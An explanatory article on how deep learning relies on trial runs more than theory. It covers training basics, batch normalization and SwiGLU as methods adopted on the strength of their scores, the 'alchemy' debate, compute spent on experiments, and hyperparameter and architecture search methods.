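# Deep learning as an experiment-driven science: architecture and hyperparameter search without guarantees on behaviour

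## What is chosen and what is learned in a neural network

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are functions with a large number of adjustable numbers. Most current systems that translate text, recognise objects in photographs or hold conversations are neural networks. People choose the layout of the network and how training will run, and the training procedure then sets the numbers by going through examples. For most of these choices, engineers have no theory yet for working out the best option in advance, so they train many networks and keep the one that scores best. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a proper theory is emerging, but grant that today's training methods came largely from trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily practice. Researchers disagree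 about how well anyone can understand, or vouch for, a system developed this way.

### A function with adjustable weights

A small network for reading handwritten digits takes 784 numbers as input, the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image, and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. It has a middle layer of 100 units, each with its own multiplier for every pixel and its own constant. Each unit multiplies the pixel values by its multipliers, adds up the products and the constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. Ten output units form similar weighted sums from those 100 results, and a fixed formula turns the ten sums into probabilities. The first layer has 78,500 multipliers and constants, and the second has 1,010. These 79,510 numbers are the network's parameters, or weights.

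The architecture is the fixed plan of how many layers the network has, how large each one is, and what connects to what. The network is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ (theta) is the list of all the weights. The function can read digits with one choice of $\theta$ but produces noise with nearly any other. The same description fits the largest systems, which according to Simon and colleagues regularly have hundreds of billions of parameters.

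Training needs a score for any given $\theta$. This score, called the loss, measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For classifiers, the usual loss on one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Averaging over all the training examples gives $L(\theta)$, which depends on the weights alone because the examples stay the same. The engineer wants few mistakes on images that nobody has collected yet, and the loss is a stand-in for that goal. Counting mistakes doesn't show how to adjust the weights, since a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the count unchanged.

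### Gradient descent

The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent, an algorithm that *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces to Cauchy in the mid-1800s. It starts from random weights and repeats one update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps. The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta_t)$, has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that would lower the loss. The learning rate, $\eta$ (eta), is a small positive number that scales the step. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all 79,510 entries of the gradient in one sweep from the output back to the input.

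For a short step, the change in the loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,|\nabla L|^2$$

and since a square is never negative, the loss goes down unless the gradient is already zero. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* uses this expansion to establish that a sufficiently small learning rate guarantees a fall in the training loss at each update.

How small the learning rate must be depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose the loss is $\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$ that starts at 1, where the gradient is 2. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.8 and the loss from 1 to 0.64. The loss drops by 0.36, close to the 0.4 that the approximation gives. A learning rate of 1.1 moves the weight to −1.2 and raises the loss to 1.44, although the approximation gives a drop of 4.4. The next step raises the loss to 2.07, and it keeps growing after that. A learning rate of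 0.001 lowers the loss at every step, but so slowly that it is still 0.67 after 100 steps.

Engineers rarely compute the gradient over the whole training set. They estimate it from a small batch of examples, take a step, and repeat with the next batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Yoshua Bengio's *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) explains that rough estimates are good enough because even the exact gradient gives the best direction only locally, so many quick steps make more progress than a few precise but slow ones. Because a batch can point the wrong way, even a small step may raise the loss on the full training set; the guarantee that small steps lower it holds only for the exact gradient.

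### The choices that training does not make

Training finds the weights, and people supply everything else: the architecture, the data, the objective (the loss to minimize) and the update rule with its settings. Bengio defines a hyperparameter as a variable that someone sets before the learning algorithm runs on the data and that the algorithm does not itself select. He calls hyperparameters "annoying knobs" and counts ten or more in a typical deep learning method. They include the learning rate, which is often the most important, as well as the batch size, the number of layers and the spread of the random starting weights.

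Whether a value is a parameter or a hyperparameter depends on what one counts as part of the algorithm. An engineer can write a second program that runs the first with different learning rates and keeps the best one, so that a program finds the learning rate. Bengio calls this outer program a hyper-learner. It usually has its own settings that somebody has to choose.

Even a few undecided settings produce a great many combinations. Suppose an engineer has chosen the architecture and the data but still has to set six hyperparameters: the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs, the spread of the starting weights, the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and the weight decay (how strongly each step pulls the weights towards zero). Five candidate values for each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ configurations, where a configuration is one complete choice of architecture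 and hyperparameters. If one training run takes an hour, a single machine needs about 21 months to train them all. Training each configuration three times from different random starts takes 46,875 runs and more than five years. If the engineer also has to choose among five options for the number of layers and five for their width, the number of configurations rises from 15,625 to 390,625.

A grid of five values is also coarse. Bengio puts typical learning rates between a millionth and 1 and advises tuning to within about a factor of two, which takes some twenty values for the learning rate alone. Engineers therefore define a search space, the set of configurations a search may try, and sample from it. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, treats an automatic search of every possible configuration as impractical, because no existing algorithm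 covers so large a space efficiently without human guidance. Dive into Deep Learning's *What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?* also points out that good settings usually do not carry over to a new dataset or architecture.

### Trial runs and the data that score them

In a trial run, an engineer trains one configuration once to see how well it scores. The score has to come from data not used in training. A large enough network can drive its training loss close to zero by memorising the examples, so an engineer who chose the number of units by training loss would tend to pick the largest network, even if it classified new digits no better.

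Engineers usually divide the data into three parts. Gradient descent adjusts the weights on the training set, the engineer compares configurations on the validation set, and the test set is used only at the end, to score the final choice. The test set must be separate because, as Bengio notes, data used to select the hyperparameters can't give an unbiased estimate of performance, since the winning configuration was chosen partly because it suited those particular examples. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

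The test set estimates the generalization error, which the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* defines as the expected loss on a random future example. The average loss over a few thousand held-out examples approximates that expectation only if they come from the same population as the future examples. A difference between the data a network receives in use and the data used to train or test it is called distribution shift. For example, a classifier that learned "sheep" from photographs of sheep on grass may rely on the grass. If the test photographs come from the same collection, the test score will be excellent, and it will not reveal that the classifier might mistake a goat in a meadow for a sheep.

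Two trial runs of the same configuration seldom end with the same weights. The program draws the starting weights at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero, and shuffles the examples before dividing them into batches. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the seed, which someone has to pick arbitrarily. Repeating a run with the same seed gives the same network, apart from rounding differences between machines, while changing the seed gives a different network and usually a slightly different score.

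Researchers test whether one ingredient of a configuration helps by running an ablation, in which they remove the ingredient, train again and compare the scores. Google discusses such a comparison for dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Only the runs with dropout have this share as a setting, and a fair comparison has to tune it first. Otherwise, dropout may score poorly only because the share was wrong. Some researchers also use "ablation" for removing a part from a trained network without retraining it, which tests what the part does in that particular network rather than what it contributes to the method.

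### Measurement, fitted regularity and proof

A claim about a neural network can rest on a measurement, on a regularity that somebody fitted to many measurements, or on a proof.

A measurement records what a particular network did on particular data, for example that it labelled 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly. That 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points because the images are a random sample. Measuring is unusually easy in this field because, as Simon and colleagues stress, researchers can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value in a network. They see complexity, rather than hidden information, as the obstacle to a theory. Most published claims for new methods are measurements. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the main justification the field accepts for a new algorithm as a better score than all earlier methods on a relevant benchmark, which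 is a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring.

A fitted regularity is a formula chosen to match many measurements and used to predict cases that nobody has measured. The best-known examples are scaling laws. Within one family of architectures, the final test loss tends to follow a power law in the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. For size alone the formula is $L = aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the results of finished runs. If $b$ were 0.1, doubling the network would cut the loss by about 7%. Simon and colleagues compare such formulas to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found in data before anyone could explain them. No one yet knows why the loss follows a power law, and no existing framework reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings, so researchers who use the formula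 outside the range of the fitted runs can rely only on its past accuracy.

A guarantee here means a proved statement that holds in every case, or with a stated probability, whenever its assumptions hold. The result about small steps is a guarantee, and it covers networks that nobody has built yet, but its assumptions can fail. In experiments that Simon and colleagues review, networks trained with the exact gradient moved towards regions where the loss curves more sharply, until the curvature in the steepest direction reached about $2/\eta$ and hovered there. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, each step overshoots by more than the last once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$ (the loss $\theta^2$ has curvature 2, so its limit is a learning rate of 1). Ordinary training can thus carry a network to the edge of the region where the small-step argument applies. The loss still falls over longer stretches,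 with oscillations. Researchers first found this in experiments, and theorists have since explained part of it.

One might want guarantees about a network's accuracy on new data, the amount of data and computation it needs to reach a given loss, and the complexity of the function it learns. A proof about the training loss does not guarantee accuracy on new data. Bengio writes that there are "no hard guarantees" that lowering the training loss will bring good performance on new examples. For simple models, classical theory gave clean guarantees about both training and accuracy. Simon and colleagues write that neural networks do better on both than those theories can guarantee or explain.

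The third is behaviour, meaning what the network does on particular inputs, including inputs that no test set contains. A hospital might want proof that altering a few pixels in an image never changes a diagnosis, and a bank might want proof that its chat assistant never gives out a customer's details. A guarantee of accuracy would satisfy neither, because an error rate of 1% allows about 10,000 errors in a million uses and does not limit how serious each one is.

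## Why design choices are settled by trial runs

Deep learning is experiment-driven, meaning that practitioners settle most design choices by scores from training runs rather than by theory. They call almost any training run an experiment, but the runs serve three purposes, and the conclusions a run supports depend heavily on its purpose.

### Selecting, testing and exploring

In a selection trial, an engineer might train the digit reader described above with 50, 100 and 200 middle units and keep the version with the best validation score. The engineer learns which width to use, but not why it scored best.

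A controlled experiment tests an explanation. Suppose a colleague claims that the 200-unit network won only because it started with so many random units that some happened to be useful before any training. If so, freezing the first layer at its random starting weights and training only the output units should reduce accuracy only slightly. The engineer can train this version to test the claim, even though nobody intends to use it.

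In exploratory runs, an engineer looks for regularities without a prediction to test. The engineer might train the network at thirty widths and plot the loss against width to see whether the points fall on a curve, which is how researchers find scaling laws.

An ablation can be used to choose a design or, as a controlled experiment, to test a theory of why the design works. If removing dropout lowers the score, an engineer has enough reason to keep it. The lower score supports a particular theory of dropout only if that theory predicted it and rival theories did not.

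Controlled experiments are the rarer kind. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that successful results in AI typically come from experiments that were not designed to confirm a prediction. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that benchmark comparisons show where a method works and how well, but that a higher score may come from a larger model, more data or more computation as easily as from the new idea.

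### Why theory rarely picks the configuration

A neural network's code and equations specify it completely. Nguyen points out that theorists run into trouble only when they try to work out what the equations imply.

Design choices interact, so engineers cannot measure the benefit of each change separately and add up the gains. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it built the language model SmolLM3, warns that components "often interact in nonlinear ways". Testing ten optional changes to a baseline takes ten trials one at a time, another 45 in pairs, and 1,024 in every combination. Hugging Face advises testing one change, keeping it if it helps, and testing the next against the improved baseline. This takes far fewer trials than testing every combination, but it misses pairs of changes that hurt separately and help together.

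The training process is also hard to predict. Nguyen attributes this to the millions or even trillions of parameters, the deeply nested non-linear functions, and a loss that is not convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path leads to the same lowest value. Without that property, the end point can depend on the starting weights, the learning rate and the order of the batches. Predicting which of two configurations will perform better would require following many thousands of updates, each of which depends on the weights left by the last. For realistic networks, the only known way to do this is usually to run the training. Exceptions include work on networks whose layers grow infinitely wide, which makes the equations much simpler. Nguyen credits this work with predicting how the best learning rate changes with model size.

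A theory of training would still need a description of the data, because the best configuration depends on it. Nobody has a usable description of photographs or web text apart from the examples themselves, and theorems tend to assume much cleaner data. Intuition about data is unreliable too. Hugging Face reports that training on a large archive of scientific papers does not improve language models and can even harm smaller ones, contrary to what one would expect. The company suggests that the papers are too specialized and uniform in style, which is plausible, but it offered this explanation after seeing the result.

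A score takes relatively little time and compute to measure. Hugging Face's standard trial trains a network of one billion parameters on 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes about a day and a half on eight graphics processors (GPUs). That is roughly 300 GPU hours, a thousandth of what the final SmolLM3 run took. Engineers can use the same score to judge a network and to improve the next one. Nguyen contrasts this with medicine, where practical and ethical limits rule out iterating this quickly. If a theorist needs a year to derive the best setting, a person or an automated agent can still find a good one within a week by running a trial.

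### How much of the computing goes on trials

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, but a few figures exist. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final training runs, the ones that produced the models they released. Hugging Face's accounts for SmolLM3 add a fourth case, measured in GPU hours rather than dollars.

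| Developer or project | Computing covered | Total | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | R&D, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | R&D, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | R&D, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| SmolLM3 | Pretraining of one model | 437,760 GPU hours | 63% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies, reported their spending when they went public in January 2026. To estimate how much of it went to final training runs, Denain and Wu converted the number of arithmetic operations used to train each released model into dollars, assuming ranges for the chips' efficiency and rental price. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain values to see how much the estimate varied. The final runs' share of MiniMax's spending depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to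 $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on research for Hailuo.

For OpenAI, Denain and Wu reused an estimate from Epoch AI, the research institute that published their analysis. The spending total comes from documents that investors received in September 2024, so the figure for the last quarter of that year is a projection. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For one of the models, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining the lowest values gives $130 million, and combining the highest gives $1.2 billion.

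The remaining 77% to 90% paid for trial runs, but also for synthetic data (training examples that models generate), basic research and models that the companies never released, and outsiders cannot separate these items. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs and after failed jobs, so they probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

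SmolLM3 is much better documented. The team ran over 100 ablations, which took 115,200 GPU hours, or 26% of the total. Debugging and a restart of the main run took another 46,080. The main run had the largest share, partly because the team started with a recipe that had worked for its previous, smaller model and an architecture modelled on Meta's Llama. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the leaders similarly need fewer trials because they can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and they draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

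### Batch normalization

Batch normalization became standard equipment on the strength of its scores, with an explanation that later failed a test. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed it as an extra step inside a network. For each unit, the step takes the outputs $y$ over the current batch, subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then rescales the result with two numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, that training sets:

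$$\hat{y} = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad z = \gamma\,\hat{y} + \beta$$

If a unit outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four examples, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 2.24, and the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an update to the earlier layers moved the outputs to 102, 104, 106 and 108, the normalized values would stay the same.

Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalization to keep each layer's inputs stable during training. A layer receives its inputs from earlier layers, whose weights change at every step, so it has to adapt to inputs that keep shifting. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training because engineers have to use low learning rates and choose the starting weights carefully. With batch normalization, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps. Within three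 years, most deep learning models used the method by default, and most researchers accepted Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of why it worked.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. If it does, making the inputs unstable again should remove the benefit. They trained an image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise after each normalization step. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every update, which left the layers' inputs less stable than in the plain network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the plain one. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

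The mean and spread of a layer's inputs might be the wrong measure of the shift that batch normalization was said to reduce, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition closer to the training process. They computed each layer's gradient before and after updating the layers beneath it, and counted the difference as the shift. Batch normalization often increased this difference. The contrast was sharpest in a 25-layer network without non-linear functions. The plain version had almost no shift, while the normalized version trained far better even though its two gradients were nearly unrelated.

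Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer step. In the normalized classifier, the gradient changed far less along the path of a step, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training, so engineers could use larger learning rates. Santurkar and colleagues also proved a limit on the slope:

$$\big\|\nabla_{y_j}\widehat{L}\big\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma_j^2}\left(\big\|\nabla_{y_j}L\big\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\big\langle \mathbf{1},\nabla_{y_j}L\big\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\big\langle \nabla_{y_j}L,\hat{y}_j\big\rangle^2\right)$$

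Here $L$ and $\widehat{L}$ are the losses without and with normalization, $y_j$ is the list of unit $j$'s outputs over a batch of $m$ examples, $\sigma_j$ is their standard deviation, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of $m$ ones, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists. The two subtracted terms are squares, so they can only lower the limit. But if $\gamma$ is much larger than $\sigma_j$, the factor in front raises the limit above the plain network's slope, and the inequality guarantees no improvement. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) claims a considerable reduction only in certain situations, for instance when $\gamma$ is smaller than $\sigma_j$. The inequality also covers only one normalized layer at one moment, and a gentler slope there does not prove that the whole run will finish sooner.

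Santurkar and colleagues got an effect like batch normalization's by dividing the outputs by various measures of their average or largest size instead of the standard deviation. These variants gave similar smoothness and trained about as well, even though the inputs shifted more than they did without normalization. They suggest that batch normalization's success may have been "somewhat serendipitous".

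Researchers have since added partial explanations that are compatible with one another. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) points to the way batch normalization separates the length of a list of weights from its direction, which lets training adjust the two independently. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes work on residual networks, which have shortcuts that skip layers. That work attributes the smoothing to batch normalization making these networks rely on their shallower paths early in training. The evidence against the original explanation is stronger than the evidence for any replacement, yet *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) still introduces internal covariate shift as a known issue for deep networks.

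### Gated linear units

Noam Shazeer did not offer an explanation at all for the layers he tested in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The transformer is the architecture behind today's large language models. Its feed-forward layers ordinarily multiply the input $x$ by a matrix of weights, apply a simple non-linear function, and multiply by a second matrix. A gated linear unit (GLU) instead computes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one set controls how much of the other passes through. In the variant called SwiGLU, the layer is

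$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2$$

where $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, $\otimes$ is the entry-by-entry product, and Swish is a smooth version of the rule that outputs a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Three matrices hold more weights than two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units to two thirds, which kept the parameters and the computation equal. The new layers still scored better. In his conclusion he wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

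*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts that the developers of the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen language models adopted SwiGLU. Six years after Shazeer's joke, researchers are still proposing reasons why it works. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood and examines how gating affects the course of training. In *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, Queiruga examines which functions the layers can approximate. Multiplying two sums of the input produces squared terms, and when the task is to reconstruct a function, Queiruga derives a loss that falls as $P^{-3}$ with the number of parameters $P$, against $P^{-2}$ for ordinary layers. Ten times as many parameters would then cut the loss a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold. Language models improve far more slowly than either rate, so the result may identify a real advantage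 of gating without explaining how large it is in practice.

### The alchemy dispute

Batch normalization was one of the examples in a well-known dispute about this way of working. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an influential earlier paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because it relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood. According to a news article, *Google AI Expert*, he argued that AI had become too important to society for such slapdash development.

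Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that in the history of technology, the working device has almost always preceded the theory. For example, people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the criticism was dangerous. By his account, researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could prove that training would converge. He compared keeping to methods with a complete theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

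LeCun's examples show that a technology can be useful long before anyone explains it. But he chose inventions that were eventually explained, so his examples don't show how long a theory of deep learning will take or which uses are safe in the meantime. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, accepted his point about practical work but defended looking under the streetlight, that is, starting with the cases that are easiest to analyze, when the goal is understanding.

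Rahimi and Recht replied in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, like the controlled tests physicists run to explain a complex system. They were not asking for more theorems or for anyone to slow down. They objected to an empiricism that had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work". They also worried that engineers adjust an architecture until gradient descent can fit it, so that a faster optimizer can then give worse results on test data. In that case, good performance comes from the match between architecture and optimizer, not from the merits of either alone. They withdrew one of their examples of unstable training because a software bug had caused it, and regretted that Rahimi had forgotten to say on stage how well batch normalization works.

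With that clarification, the two sides mostly agree. Both hold that the methods work, that researchers do not understand them well enough, and that inventors should not wait for theorists. They still differ over how much a good score justifies. Rahimi and Recht call "because it worked" a justification of last resort, while LeCun worries more that the field will discard working methods because they lack a proof. Five months after the speech, Santurkar and colleagues published an experiment close to what Rahimi and Recht had asked for in the addendum, and thanked them for comments on a draft.

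The debate has since shifted to what should count as good research. Nguyen notes that doctors also use treatments they can't fully explain, and nobody calls medicine alchemy. But he thinks biologists can often assign a question to molecules or to cells, whereas deep learning researchers frequently can't tell whether a network's behaviour comes from individual units, the training procedure or the data. In his view, testing has replaced understanding in deep learning. He expects this to keep producing more capable systems, but doubts that it will be enough to rule out harmful behaviour. He also mentions a possible early step towards a more predictive science, the emerging theory of training that Simon and colleagues argue for.

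Diaz-Rodriguez proposes a different way of judging papers. A researcher should state an idea about how networks work, derive a visible pattern (a "signature") that it predicts in a realistic network, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. One case he gives is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples and of their labels. The idea is that this makes the network behave almost linearly between examples. The signature is that its outputs should change roughly in proportion to the mix as one image gradually blends into another, which a researcher can check directly.

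He also reports the objection that a researcher can tune a small, purpose-built experiment, perhaps without noticing, until it confirms a favoured explanation, while a benchmark gain is harder to manipulate. He answers that researchers should spell out the signature and include control cases in which the idea predicts no effect. The history of batch normalization partly supports both views. The benchmark scores of 2015 correctly identified a useful method, but further benchmark wins could not have exposed the mistaken explanation, because the method would have scored just as well whatever the reason it worked. Researchers found the mistake by testing a network with deliberately disturbed inputs, which nobody would have entered on a leaderboard.

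## How architecture and hyperparameter search works

An engineer who chooses networks by their scores still has to decide which configurations to train. A search method is a procedure for making that decision. Let $\lambda$ (lambda) stand for a configuration, $\Lambda$ for the search space, and $\hat\theta(\lambda)$ for the weights that training with $\lambda$ produces. The search looks for

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda} V(\lambda), \qquad V(\lambda)=L_{\text{val}}\big(\hat\theta(\lambda)\big)$$

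which is the configuration whose trained network has the lowest validation loss.

Training also minimizes a loss, but that problem is far easier. Gradient descent takes a step after looking at one batch of examples, while computing a single value of $V$ requires a whole training run. The search also usually has no gradient to follow. The number of layers can only change in whole steps, and differentiating a finished run with respect to its learning rate takes too much computation except for short runs. The search therefore relies on a growing list of configurations and their scores, each slightly noisy because of the seed. Researchers call this black-box optimization.

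### Grid search and random search

In grid search, the engineer picks a few values for each hyperparameter and trains every combination. This takes a lot of runs, and the engineer learns little from many of them. Suppose the learning rate matters a lot for some task and weight decay hardly matters. A grid of three values for each takes nine runs but tests only three learning rates, three times each. Nine random configurations would test nine different learning rates.

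Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found that only a few hyperparameters had much effect on each dataset they examined. These differed between datasets, so an engineer could not leave out the same ones every time. Random search found networks as good as those from grid search, or better, in a small fraction of the computing time.

Random search also comes with a guarantee that anyone can check. A random draw misses the best 5% of the search space with probability 0.95. Sixty independent draws all miss it with probability $0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$, so the chance that at least one of them hits is about 95%. In general, $n$ draws include one from the best fraction $q$ with probability

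$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Random search needs 299 independent draws for a 95% chance of trying at least one of the best 1% of configurations. This holds for any number of hyperparameters, however the loss depends on them.

Which configurations make up the best 5% depends on how the engineer samples them. If she draws learning rates evenly between a millionth and 1, nine tenths of them will be above 0.1. If she draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale, only a sixth will be. Good configurations can also be much rarer than one in twenty. If a network trains well only when each of six hyperparameters falls in a particular third of its range, one configuration in 729 is good, and the engineer needs about 2,200 trials for a 95% chance of drawing one.

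### Using earlier trials to choose the next

Bayesian optimization, unlike random search, uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the score of configurations nobody has trained yet. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard loop. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for every configuration. An acquisition function combines the two into a measure of how useful a trial would be. The program trains the configuration with the highest value, adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats.

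A common acquisition function is the expected improvement on the best loss so far, $V_{\min}$:

$$\mathrm{EI} = (V_{\min}-\mu)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{V_{\min}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

$\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of $z$. Suppose the best loss so far is 0.30. A configuration close to the current best has a predicted loss of 0.29 with an uncertainty of 0.01, which gives an expected improvement of 0.0108. Another, in a region with few trials, has a predicted loss of 0.32 with an uncertainty of 0.05, which gives an expected improvement of 0.0115. The program trains the second configuration next, even though its loss will probably be higher. Without trying uncertain configurations like this one, the search would tend to stay near the first decent configuration it found.

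The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models which settings led to good and bad scores, rather than predicting scores from settings. It sorts the finished trials into a good group, say the best fifth, and the rest, and estimates how often each value occurs in each group. If 80% of the good trials used a learning rate near 0.001 but only 10% of the others did, the ratio for values near 0.001 is 8. TPE trains candidates with a high ratio. Because it only needs these frequencies, it easily handles choices with no natural order, such as the type of layer.

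CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, keeps a normal distribution over the search space. It samples configurations from this distribution, moves the mean towards those that scored well, and widens the distribution along the directions in which scores improved.

### Stopping weak runs early

Many bad configurations look bad soon after training starts. Successive halving exploits this by training many configurations briefly, dropping the worse half, and giving the survivors more time. With 16 configurations and a full training length of 16 epochs, it goes as follows:

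| Round | Networks in training | Epochs each has completed by the end | Epochs computed in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |

The total is 48 epochs. Training all 16 configurations to the end would take 256, so the method saves 81% of the computation. This assumes that each network can continue from its saved weights. However, engineers often lower the learning rate gradually over the planned length of a run, in which case a one-epoch run differs from the first epoch of a sixteen-epoch run. If every round has to start again from random weights, the total is 80 epochs and the saving is 69%.

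Successive halving can discard the configuration that would have finished best if that configuration starts slowly. A low learning rate, for example, often looks poor after one epoch and good after sixteen. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2016) worked out when halving is safe. Suppose that after $t$ epochs every network's loss is within $\gamma(t)$ of its final value, and that the best configuration will finish 0.04 below another one. Once $\gamma(t)$ is below 0.02, the best configuration must already be ahead, because its current loss is less than 0.02 above its final value and the other's is less than 0.02 below its own. With enough epochs in each round, successive halving therefore returns the best of the configurations it started with. The number of epochs needed depends on how fast the losses settle and how close together they finish, and nobody knows either before the runs have ended.

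Training programs that lead early can fall behind later. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) found this in *Auto-Research Arena*, a benchmark for AI agents that rewrite training programs. They took six programs that agents had selected in 10-minute runs for reaching a set quality with less time, data or updates, and retrained them for an hour alongside the original program for comparison. Several led the original for more than 40 minutes, but all six were behind by the end of the hour. In two programs they examined, the learning rate had dropped to zero or close to it within the first half hour, which suited a short run but held back a long one.

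Hyperband avoids relying on a single schedule by running successive halving several times, varying how soon it discards configurations. For a maximum of 16 epochs, it starts 16 configurations at 1 epoch, 10 at 2 epochs, 7 at 4, and 5 at 8, and trains another 5 for the full 16. The five schedules use roughly the same amount of compute, so at worst the search needs about five times as much as the most suitable schedule alone.

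Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced at DeepMind in 2017, trains a group of networks in parallel with different hyperparameters and changes those hyperparameters during training. Periodically, each network in the worst-performing fifth copies the weights and hyperparameters of one in the best-performing fifth, and the program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2. A learning rate might start at 0.1, change to 0.12 and then 0.096, and eventually reach 0.01. The method produces one trained network and a schedule of values for each hyperparameter instead of a single best value, so an engineer who wants to repeat the result has to replay the schedule.

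### Neural architecture search

Researchers used the same ideas to choose the network's layout, which they call neural architecture search. They usually divide a method into three parts. The search space is the set of layouts the search may try, for instance every way of connecting seven layers drawn from five types. The search strategy picks the next layout to test, and it can be random sampling, evolution, Bayesian optimization or reinforcement learning. The performance estimate scores a layout, either by training it fully or by using a substitute that takes less compute, such as a shorter run.

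Zoph and Le (2016) drew wide attention to the field with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. A small network, the controller, generated the design of a larger one piece by piece, including the height, width and number of filters in each layer. The researchers trained the larger network and used its validation accuracy to adjust the controller, so that choices that led to high accuracy became more likely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained 12,800 networks designed by the controller, using up to 800 GPUs at once. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, close to the error rate of the best hand-designed networks of the time. According to a later paper from the same group, the search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, equivalent to about 61 years on one GPU.

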